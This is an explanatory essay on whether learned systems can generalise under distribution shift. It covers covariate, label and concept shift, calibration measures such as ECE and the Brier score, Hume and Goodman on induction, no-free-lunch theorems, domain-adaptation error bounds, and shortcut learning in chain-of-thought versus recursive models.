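# Can learned systems go beyond their training data to find truth under distribution shift?

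## What do distribution shift, calibration and "beyond the data" mean?

Machine learning builds a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Each example pairs an input x, such as a chest X-ray, with an output y, such as a diagnosis. A training procedure adjusts a function f until f(x) is close to y on most of the examples, and people then use f on unlabelled inputs. Spam filters and image classifiers work this way, as do language models, for which x is a stretch of text and y is the next word or piece of a word.

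Statisticians treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), the training distribution. In use, the learned function is applied to cases from a distribution Q(x, y), and distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The function's error under either distribution is the average share of cases from that distribution that it gets wrong. A developer who tests on held-back examples measures the error under P, but the people who rely on the system are affected by the error under Q. If P and Q are the same, the test is a fair guide to that error. Under distribution shift, a good test score guarantees nothing about the error under Q without an assumption about what the two distributions have in common.

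### Three kinds of shift

An example from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, can illustrate the three main kinds of distribution shift. In August, a clinic trains a pneumonia predictor on the previous year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For several months the predictor also flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in January it flags 5%. The predictor is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. Whether to trust the 5% depends on how they changed.

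Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation of output to input does not: Q(x, y) = Q(x) P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability of diagnosis y given X-ray x. Perhaps the clinic has started to take in many older patients. The probability of each diagnosis given a particular X-ray is the same as it was in August, but more of the X-rays show old lungs. A perfect rule would still be correct, but real rules are imperfect. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that a fit to limited data can favour a simple function that does well where training inputs were plentiful and badly where the new inputs fall. A common fix is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that the examples most like the new patients count for more.

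Under *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but each outcome produces the same sort of input as before: Q(x, y) = Q(y) P(x|y). Lipton and colleagues assume this in their January example, where an outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray. The probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray still changes. If a shadow is 100 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that shadow has about a 9% chance of pneumonia when 0.1% of patients are ill, and about an 84% chance when 5% are. A predictor calibrated to August's rate will therefore underestimate the chance of pneumonia in January, so the true January rate might be above the 5% it flags.

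Because the disease still looks the same, the clinic can estimate the true rate without any new diagnoses. Suppose f flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 0.02% of those who do not, which together give August's 0.1%. If the January rate is r, then 0.05 = 0.8r + 0.0002(1 − r), so r is about 6.2%. Lipton and colleagues do the same for many diagnoses at once by inverting a table of how often the predictor gives each diagnosis to patients with each condition. They prove that the estimate converges on the true rates as the data grow, provided that the change is label shift and every diagnosis appeared in the training set.

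*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels: P(y|x) changes while the inputs stay the same. In Dombrowski and colleagues' pneumonia example, patchy "ground-glass" opacity that doctors labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards be labelled as COVID-19 pneumonia, even though the pixels are the same. Reweighting the old examples cannot help, because they still have the old labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest shift for any inductive model, because nothing can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs. But the change is far from arbitrary for a radiologist who knows that a new virus is circulating and roughly what it does to lungs.

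The kinds of shift are harder to separate than their formulas suggest. Label shift also changes P(y|x), as the jump from 9% to 84% shows. It differs from concept shift because P(x|y) stays the same, which lets the clinic use it to calculate the new P(y|x). The kinds also occur together. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) write in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that joint shifts are more common than not in medicine. For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia and the mean age was 63, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where the figures were 1.2% and 47. The two sites' labels also came from different procedures, so the difference between the sites doesn't fit any single kind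 of shift.

### Support, and a confusion about extrapolation

All of this assumes that old and new cases overlap. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. Suppose every August X-ray came from an adult and the clinic then opens a children's ward. P gives children's X-rays zero probability, so P(y|x) is undefined for them and can neither stay stable nor shift. This is why *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats the usual definitions of concept shift as ill-defined where supports differ, and why Lipton and colleagues call learning for Q from P impossible in general. In practice, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that the training data lack. A looser term, *out-of-distribution*, covers any input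 or task that the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

Leaving the support is different from extrapolating in the geometric sense. In geometry, a new point interpolates if it lies inside the convex hull of the old ones and extrapolates if it lies outside. On a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this distinction is of little use for images. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d old ones. At d = 100 that is around 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Almost all ordinary test images lie outside the hull of the training images, and classifiers do well on them. The claim that models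 can only interpolate is therefore false if it refers to the convex hull, and needs evidence if it refers to the support.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a system gives to events and how often those events occur. As Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, roughly 60 of 100 events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 0.6 will occur, and roughly 90 of 100 that it puts at 0.9, but calibration does not show which ones.

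The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a system makes 100 predictions with 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, then makes 100 with 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

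A second system could assign 0.7 to each of the same 200 answers. Since 140 of them, or 70%, are right, its ECE is exactly zero. But its forecasts no longer separate the safer answers from the shakier ones, as the original forecasts did. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

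The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the bins. Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3.

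| Confidence stated | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The miscalibrated system has the better Brier score. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule and ECE is not. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

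In practice, improving calibration can greatly reduce accuracy. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a published method for adjusting the probabilities of image classifiers after training. On a benchmark with 100 classes, the method cut the average calibration error by more than 90%, but it also more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. Another adjustment, a smoothed version of isotonic regression, improved calibration a little with almost no loss of accuracy.

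ECE can be worse for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities than for one who always gives the same number. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who reports each true probability gets an ECE of at least one third, because every forecast is different and so has its own bin, where the observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. Wide bins reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, and Hartline and colleagues designed a different measure to fix it. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless accuracy or a proper score comes with it.

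A system is also calibrated only for a particular distribution. The 9% chance of illness that the system gave for the shadow on the X-ray was correct in August. In January the system had not changed, but 84% of the patients with that shadow were ill.

### Four senses of "beyond the data"

In the most modest sense, a system goes beyond its data when it gets new cases of a familiar kind right, such as an X-ray of another adult from the same clinic in the same season. The case is not in the training set, but it is well inside the support of the training distribution. Every useful learned system does this, and hardly anyone disputes it.

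Predicting correctly on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, like the children's X-rays, is a stronger achievement because no training examples like these constrained the function.

A system might also need a concept that the data lack. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, test this with arithmetic. They train small language models on sums of the digits 1 to 9, then give them sums that involve zero. The character "0" does occur in training, as the last digit of answers such as 10, so the models have seen the symbol but not zero as a number. Similarly, a medical classifier that chose among the diagnoses known before 2020 could not answer "COVID-19".

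Finally, a system might reach a conclusion that its data contradict. COVID-19 had no code in the international classification of diseases until April 2020, and Butler and colleagues recount that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A system that identified those patients as having a new disease would have been correct, but it would have been marked wrong when scored against the hospital's records.

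That last case depends on the difference between truth about the world and agreement with the data. The labels in the pneumonia example record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia, which is good evidence of pneumonia but not the same as having it. Castro and colleagues make the same point about scans on which people have outlined organs. A model trained on these scans learns to reproduce the outlines, which match the true anatomy only as far as the annotators got it right. Labels from a biopsy reflect the disease more directly.

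For language models the gap is wider, because the "label" is whatever somebody wrote next. If 70 of every 100 documents complete a sentence with the same mistake, an ideal predictor of text gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. That probability is perfectly calibrated to the text but badly off as a degree of belief in the claim. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text. *Post-training* is the later training on instructions, human preferences or checked answers, and it can move the target from likely text towards true statements, or merely towards statements that people like.

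### Three means of getting there

To go beyond the data in any of these senses, a learner needs something besides the data. One source is *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Some such preference is unavoidable because the examples alone don't determine the answers for unseen cases. Höltgen gives a casino example that relies almost entirely on assumption. A visitor is shown an eight-sided die and a twenty-sided die that nobody has thrown yet. If the visitor assumes both are fair, they can immediately assign a probability of 1/8 to each face of the first and 1/20 to each face of the second.

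*Computation* on what is already known is another source. From those two numbers, and the assumption that the dice do not affect each other, the visitor can work out the chance of any combination, such as 1/160 for an eight and a twenty. The visitor has learned no new fact about the dice, but may well not have known that number before calculating it. Similarly, many mathematical conclusions follow from familiar premises but have not yet been drawn by anyone.

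The remaining source is *new evidence or feedback*. If the dice are loaded, we can find out only by throwing or measuring them. For a learned system, feedback often comes from a checker, a procedure outside the model that tests an answer, such as an experiment, a program test or a proof checker. A proof checker is a borderline case because its verdict follows from the axioms and is in one sense more computation, but it still provides information that the model had not established by itself.

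The clinic's estimate of 6.2% drew on all three. The unlabelled January X-rays were new evidence, solving the equation was computation, and the belief that pneumonia still looked the same on film was an assumption. If a new virus had been filling the beds, the equation would have returned the same 6.2%, and the clinic would have needed laboratory tests to find out.

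## What can any learner know from its data alone?

The clinic's X-rays could not show whether pneumonia still looked the same on film. David Hume raised the general form of this problem in 1739. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument from an example about bread. All the bread of a certain appearance that we have eaten so far has nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that assumption, because the next loaf could poison us without any contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because inferring that nature will stay regular from its past regularity already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that custom or habit leads us to infer the future from the past. He did not advise giving up the habit, and he suspected that it serves us better than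 reasoning would.

One reply is that logic might at least show that the next loaf will *probably* be nourishing. Statistical learning theory proves results of roughly this kind, but it assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution, and this assumption plays the same role as Hume's principle.

Someone who assumes that the future will resemble the past must still decide in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented colour word, *grue*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines an object as grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. A gemologist who examines a thousand emeralds before t and finds them all green has therefore also examined a thousand grue emeralds. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for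 an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

Whether "grue" or "green" mentions a time depends on the words one starts with, so the time in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", and for them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. Goodman favored "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions and have never used "grue". That is a fact about the history of our language, and it is not in the notebook's observations of emeralds.

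The same problem arises with numbers. Let f(x) = x for all x, and let g(x) = x up to 1 but 2 − x beyond it. If every training example has an x between 0 and 1, the two functions fit the data equally well, yet at x = 1.8, f gives 1.8 and g gives 0.2. A million more examples between 0 and 1 would not help to choose between them, but a single one at x = 1.8 would. Most people would guess f, and so would a program that fits straight lines, but g is an ordinary function too. If someone walks away from home at 1 km/h for an hour and then walks back at the same speed, g(x) is their distance from home in kilometres after x hours.

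### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of observation into a theorem about all learning algorithms. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with an example. Each morning for three days, we predict whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each day from the days before. The table compares two of these rules, both of which predict T on the first day.

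| What happened | Errors if we predict the same as yesterday | Errors if we predict the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one. The other 126 rules have the same tally, so if all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average. Wolpert's theorem extends this to classification. Every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on cases it did not see in training, when that error is averaged uniformly over all possible labelings of the cases.

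The theorem depends heavily on the uniform average. If all histories are equally likely, then a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row leave the chance of a tasty one tomorrow at 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early response by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that learning is impossible by definition in such a universe, so it isn't surprising that all algorithms do equally well there. Wolpert argued that anyone who believes the world favours a particular algorithm owes a formal justification for that belief, but he never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden of justification on Wolpert instead, since the uniform distribution over possible worlds is also an assumption, and it is hard to say what a probability distribution over worlds would mean.

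Without any averaging, we can still make the weaker claim that every algorithm that uses data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, a learner that always continues the straight line is wrong about the walker who turns round, while a learner that always predicts a turn gets the walker right but is wrong about a train that keeps going straight.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think some algorithms can still be better justified than others, because most standard algorithms take a *model* as input as well as data. A model is a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. *Empirical risk minimisation*, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest training errors. In learning theory, one can prove that, for a suitable set of candidates and enough data from one distribution, this comes close to the best candidate in the set. No similar guarantee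 can be proved for picking the candidate with the *most* training errors. But the justification is relative to the model, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that no model has an absolute justification, not even one made up of simple rules.

### Real problems have structure

In practice, a few kinds of neural network do well on many different problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) attribute this to real data being compressible. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Fewer than one in 500,000 possible strings can be shortened by even 20 bits, so a uniform average over all possible datasets is almost entirely an average over noise. But Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real image and tabular datasets far below the size expected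 of random labels.

They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in domains they weren't designed for. When they rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision, the networks still generalised, and a mathematical guarantee explained most of their performance. The language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas than to complicated ones. Untrained language models with random weights also assigned higher probability to simple sequences.

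This is good evidence that the preference for simplicity comes partly from the architecture and that it suits the problems we have met so far. It doesn't answer Hume, because those problems were compressible and the next one might not be. It also doesn't fully answer Goodman, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the grue hypothesis is the short one in a language with "grue" built in. This matters less for large datasets, because switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount.

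A more practical limitation is that the guarantees given by Goldblum and colleagues apply only to new cases from the training distribution. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between an algorithm generalising badly on a learning problem and a trained model failing on a test case from outside the training distribution. Such guarantees no longer hold under distribution shift, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, so a new guarantee needs assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related.

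### A bound on error after a shift

The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter that a company trains on the email of its current users (the source, S) and then gives to a new user (the target, T). Let H be the set of rules from which the learner chooses. For every rule h in H,

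target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The source error is the share of the current users' messages that h misclassifies. A developer can estimate it from labelled email.

The term d(S, T) is the *HΔH-divergence*, which measures how much the current users' email differs from the new user's in ways that affect whether two rules in H agree. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of the current users' messages and some fraction of the new user's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs of rules. A developer can estimate it without knowing which messages are spam, by training another classifier to distinguish the current users' email from the new user's. With finite samples, the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

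The remaining term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is small, one filter would suit everybody. If it is large, people disagree about what counts as spam, or H has no rule that captures what they agree on.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the new user's email, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate on the current users' email by at most half the divergence. On the current users' email, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these errors gives the bound.

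Suppose the filter misclassifies 3% of the current users' messages, the largest gap in disagreement is 20 percentage points, and the best shared filter would misclassify 1% of the current users' messages and 3% of the new user's. Then d(S, T) is 0.4, λ is 0.04, and the filter's error rate on the new user's messages is at most 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.27, or 27%. The true rate could be much lower, because the bound covers the worst pair of rules in H.

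The worst pair is sometimes the relevant one. Suppose we turn f and g into classifiers that report only whether the output is above ½. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target inputs between 1 and 2. The classifiers agree on every training input but disagree on every target input above 1.5, which is half of them. If H contains just these two classifiers and one of them is true, the source error is 0, half the divergence is 0.5 and λ is 0. The bound on the target error is therefore 50%, which is exactly the error a learner makes if it picks the wrong classifier.

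### What unlabelled data cannot fix

Many neural network methods try to shrink the divergence in the bound by transforming the inputs until source and target look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues show with a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this can fail. The source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with a positive label above −0.5. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with a positive label below 1.5. A rule that answers "positive" between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere, so λ starts at 0. The transformation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the divergence is zero, but the source and target labels are opposite at every point. A classifier that is perfect on the transformed source is therefore wrong about every target case. λ has risen from 0 to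 1, and a developer without target labels would not notice.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions a learner needs if it has labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. They considered a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, in which the correct label for each input stays the same. They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough.

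The classifiers made from f and g show why a small λ is not enough. A small divergence is not enough either. Suppose all the even-numbered houses on a street have gas heating and all the odd-numbered ones have electric. The learner trains on the even side and must predict the heating on the odd side. If its rules all have the form "gas up to number n, electric after that" or the reverse, they can barely separate the two sides, so the divergence is tiny. House number determines the type of heating, so this is a covariate shift. Yet the learner will predict gas everywhere and be wrong about every odd-numbered house.

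The same work casts doubt on reweighting the training examples, the common remedy for covariate shift. Reweighting can help considerably on one problem and do serious damage on another, even though the two look identical in all the data available to the learner.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can still require a very large number of examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that the source and target are closely related and that a rule from a small known set labels the target perfectly. Even then, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, though most of them can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are usually easy to collect.

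*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives a partial solution by letting the learner decline to return a classifier. The algorithm runs a test on labelled training data and unlabelled target data. If the data pass, it returns a classifier whose target error is low with high probability; otherwise it returns nothing. The test must pass with high probability when the training and target inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a test that always fails.

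Such a test is easy to design for f and g. The two classifiers fit the training data equally well and disagree only above 1.5, so the learner counts how many unlabelled target inputs fall there. If 1% do, either classifier will be wrong at most 1% of the time, whichever one is true. If half do, the learner declines. Real sets of rules contain far too many candidates to compare pair by pair. Klivans and colleagues found efficient tests for some standard sets, such as rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, when the training inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

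The escape is partial because the test examines only the inputs, not the labels. In its simplest form, the guarantee assumes that one rule from the set labels both the training and the target cases correctly. If no rule does, the guarantee again includes a version of λ. After a concept shift such as the relabelling of pneumonia in 2020, the classifier could be wrong even if the unlabelled X-rays pass the test.

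### What an agent must know to survive many shifts

These results concern when a learner can cope with one shift. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with a great many shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

They measure how well the agent copes by its *regret*, the gap between its expected payoff and the best payoff available. The shifts are interventions and mixtures of interventions. In an intervention, something outside the system sets a variable or changes how that variable behaves.

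An agent's choices can reveal its causal model. Suppose an agent bets each morning on whether a lawn is wet, and wins if it is right. The lawn is naturally wet on 20% of mornings, but a gardener also soaks it on a randomly chosen share q of mornings, and the agent knows q. The chance of a wet lawn is then q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An agent with no regret will switch its bet from "dry" to "wet" at that point. An observer who sees where it switches can solve for the 20%, even if the agent never states a probability.

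An observer can infer an approximate model from an imperfect agent. If the agent waits until q = 0.39 to switch, its chance of winning falls by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the observer infers 18% instead of 20%. By repeating the exercise while holding other variables fixed, such as whether it rained, the observer can also work out which of them affect the lawn.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a bet does not affect the lawn. It also assumes that the best decision changes under at least some shifts, since an agent that should always do the same thing needs no model. The agent must know which shift has occurred and have low regret over a very wide range of shifts. The result fails in some exceptional environments, but these have probability zero if the environment's parameters vary continuously.

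Few current AI systems have shown low regret across such a range, so the theorem does not prove that they have causal models. It does imply that they would need one to succeed across that range, and passive data may not be enough to learn it. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but records of readings and storms alone fit a world in which the needle causes the weather just as well as one in which air pressure causes both. If the records do not determine the causal model, no agent can be sure from them alone that it will do well under every intervention. It also needs experiments or assumptions about what causes what. The proof applies to any agent that meets its conditions, so by itself it does not support the claim that only people reason causally.

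### Having the right rule and choosing a shortcut

Several rules can fit the same data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a preference for simplicity can lead a model to choose the wrong one.

They study a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. For new cases from the training distribution, this works well. If the chosen rule takes k bits to describe and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

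error ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Adding irrelevant candidate rules raises the bound only slightly. If the learner has a million times as many equally plausible rules, each description grows by about 20 bits, and with 10,000 examples the bound rises by 0.14 percentage points. This is a good argument for large, general models, but it doesn't cover cases from a different distribution than the training data.

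Suppose a learner must recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training data contain every string of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept 01 and 0011" fits the data perfectly and may well be shorter than a rule that counts. If so, a learner that prefers shorter rules will pick it and wrongly reject 000111. Such a rule is called a *shortcut* because it fits the training data by using a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Grote and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images.

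In language models, shortcuts can come from text that is irrelevant to the current step. In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes its intermediate steps into one growing text and can read all of it at every step. A *recursive* language model opens an empty context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer. To compute add(square(double(2)), 1), it would work out double(2) without seeing the rest of the expression.

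Yang and colleagues prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with little overhead, so it can represent the right rule. They then prove that if the shortest rule that reads the whole text is shorter than the shortest rule that reads only the subproblem, the whole-text rule must fail on some subproblem from the training data when that subproblem appears alone. If it answered all of them correctly, it would itself be a rule that works from the subproblem alone, so the shortest such rule could not be longer than it.

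To test this, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. Both kinds of model learned from the same expressions, whose written-out computations were at most 595 tokens (the units of text a model reads) long. The test set included much longer computations.

| Length of computation, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
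|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model does about as well as random guessing among ten digits. Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts to test whether they could cause failures like this. In one version, a value deep in the computation always equalled the final answer during training, but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model got 100% right under training conditions and 7% in the test, where it gave the planted value as its answer in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which could not see that value when it gave its final answer, got 87.3% in the test. Across six such setups, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% after the change, and the recursive model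 scored between 86% and 99.7%.

These are small models on artificial problems, and large chain-of-thought models train on far more varied text, which should stop many shortcuts from working. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail even when the right rule is well within its capacity. Isolating the subproblems also required somebody to know that the answer to each one depends on nothing outside it. That was true of these expressions, but a recursive model would be at a disadvantage reading a novel, where the meaning of a sentence can depend on something 300 pages earlier. And the guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to 76.4% to subproblems that were longer than any the model had seen.

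### Do models only interpolate?

Balestriero and colleagues' result on convex hulls shows that models do extrapolate in the geometric sense, so the common summary of such failures, that models can only interpolate, is false in that sense. The result doesn't show that models can reach far beyond their data, because with enough dimensions a point can be outside the hull of the training data and still resemble that data in every way that matters.

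Suppose each input has 100 coordinates but the correct answer depends only on the first. With 1,000 training examples, a new input from the same distribution is almost certain to lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs, but its first coordinate has a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and largest values in the training data. The same input can therefore require extrapolation from a learner that uses all 100 coordinates but only interpolation from one that uses just the first.

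The recursive models illustrate this. A computation five times longer than any in training is outside the support of the training distribution when taken as a whole text, but most of its subproblems are familiar. Whether the model "went beyond its data" depends on which of these descriptions we use, and the model succeeded because its design made it work through the subproblems one at a time. At x = 1.8, the input is a single coordinate and has no familiar parts. A model can still be right there, and will be if it is biased toward straight lines and the truth is straight, but its data cannot confirm that it is right.

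### Limits that bind every learner

The example of f and g applies to people as well as machines. A person who knew only the values between 0 and 1 could not tell which function was true. The impossibility theorems also apply to any method that has no labels from the target. Arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a learner could extend, and missing-mass theorems limit what a learner can get right about facts absent from its sample.

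Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the no-free-lunch theorem covers formal rules that turn data into conclusions, and that everyday human reasoning may not be such a rule. But people still face Hume's problem. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha have argued that each inductive inference depends on some local assumption, such as that loaves from the same baker are alike, rather than on a single principle of uniformity. This is closer to how people justify their conclusions, but each local assumption still needs support, which will rest on further assumptions.

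Human and machine induction are also hard to separate in practice. *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, by Spelda and Stritecky, describes two tiers of inference whenever someone uses a trained model. The model infers from its training cases to new ones, and a person infers that conditions in use will be enough like those in testing. Both inferences go from the observed to the unobserved, so they face the same problem of justification.

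What a learner can have without assumptions about the world is a weaker guarantee, provided that it gets feedback. Spelda and Stritecky draw on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who proposed that we stop trying to prove any method reliable and instead combine the available methods, giving more weight to those with the best record. If m methods each make a prediction in every round, and the true outcome is then revealed, the combination's average score after n rounds is at most

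1.78 × √(ln m / n)

below that of the best single method, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. This holds however the world behaves, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But it is a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best method available, which may be poor. If all ten methods predict f in a world that follows g, their weighted average also predicts f, however much feedback arrives, and the predictions will improve only once somebody adds a method that predicts g.

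## Why does confidence stop matching accuracy when the data shift?

A learner trained only on inputs between 0 and 1 cannot determine whether f or g is right at x = 1.8. It could still be useful if it gave each a probability of 50%, because people would then know to look for more evidence. But learned systems often assign high confidence to their answers on unfamiliar inputs, even when their confidence was accurate on familiar ones.

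One reason is that calibration averages accuracy over all the cases that get the same score, so it depends on how common each kind of case is. Suppose two X-ray machines each supply half of a clinic's images, and a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 equally often to images from each. At that confidence, it classifies 90% of the newer machine's images correctly and 70% of the older one's, which averages to 80%, so it is calibrated. If the newer machine then breaks down for most of the year and the older one supplies nine images in ten, accuracy at that confidence falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%, even though neither the classifier nor the correct diagnosis for any image has changed.

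A classifier that gave the true probability for each image would stay calibrated under this change and any other covariate shift within the support. Calibration alone is a much weaker property. A developer could strengthen it by calibrating the classifier separately for each machine, which would replace the 0.8 with 0.9 for one machine and 0.7 for the other, but the developer would first have to realize that the machine matters.

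### How a score of 0.8 becomes 0.31

Under label shift, even probabilities that were correct for the training data become wrong. Suppose half of the patients in the training data were ill, and a hospital then uses the classifier in a screening programme where only 10% of people are ill. The illness looks the same in medical images of both groups.

Of 1,000 training patients, 500 were ill and 500 healthy. The classifier gave a score of 0.8 to 200 of the ill patients and 50 of the healthy ones. Of those 250 patients, 80% were ill, so the score was right. Of 1,000 people in the screening programme, 100 are ill and 900 healthy. The classifier still gives a score of 0.8 to 40% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, which is now 40 ill people and 90 healthy ones. The chance of illness at that score is therefore 40/130, or about 31%.

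The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of health:

new odds for the patient = old odds for the patient × (new odds in the population / old odds in the population)

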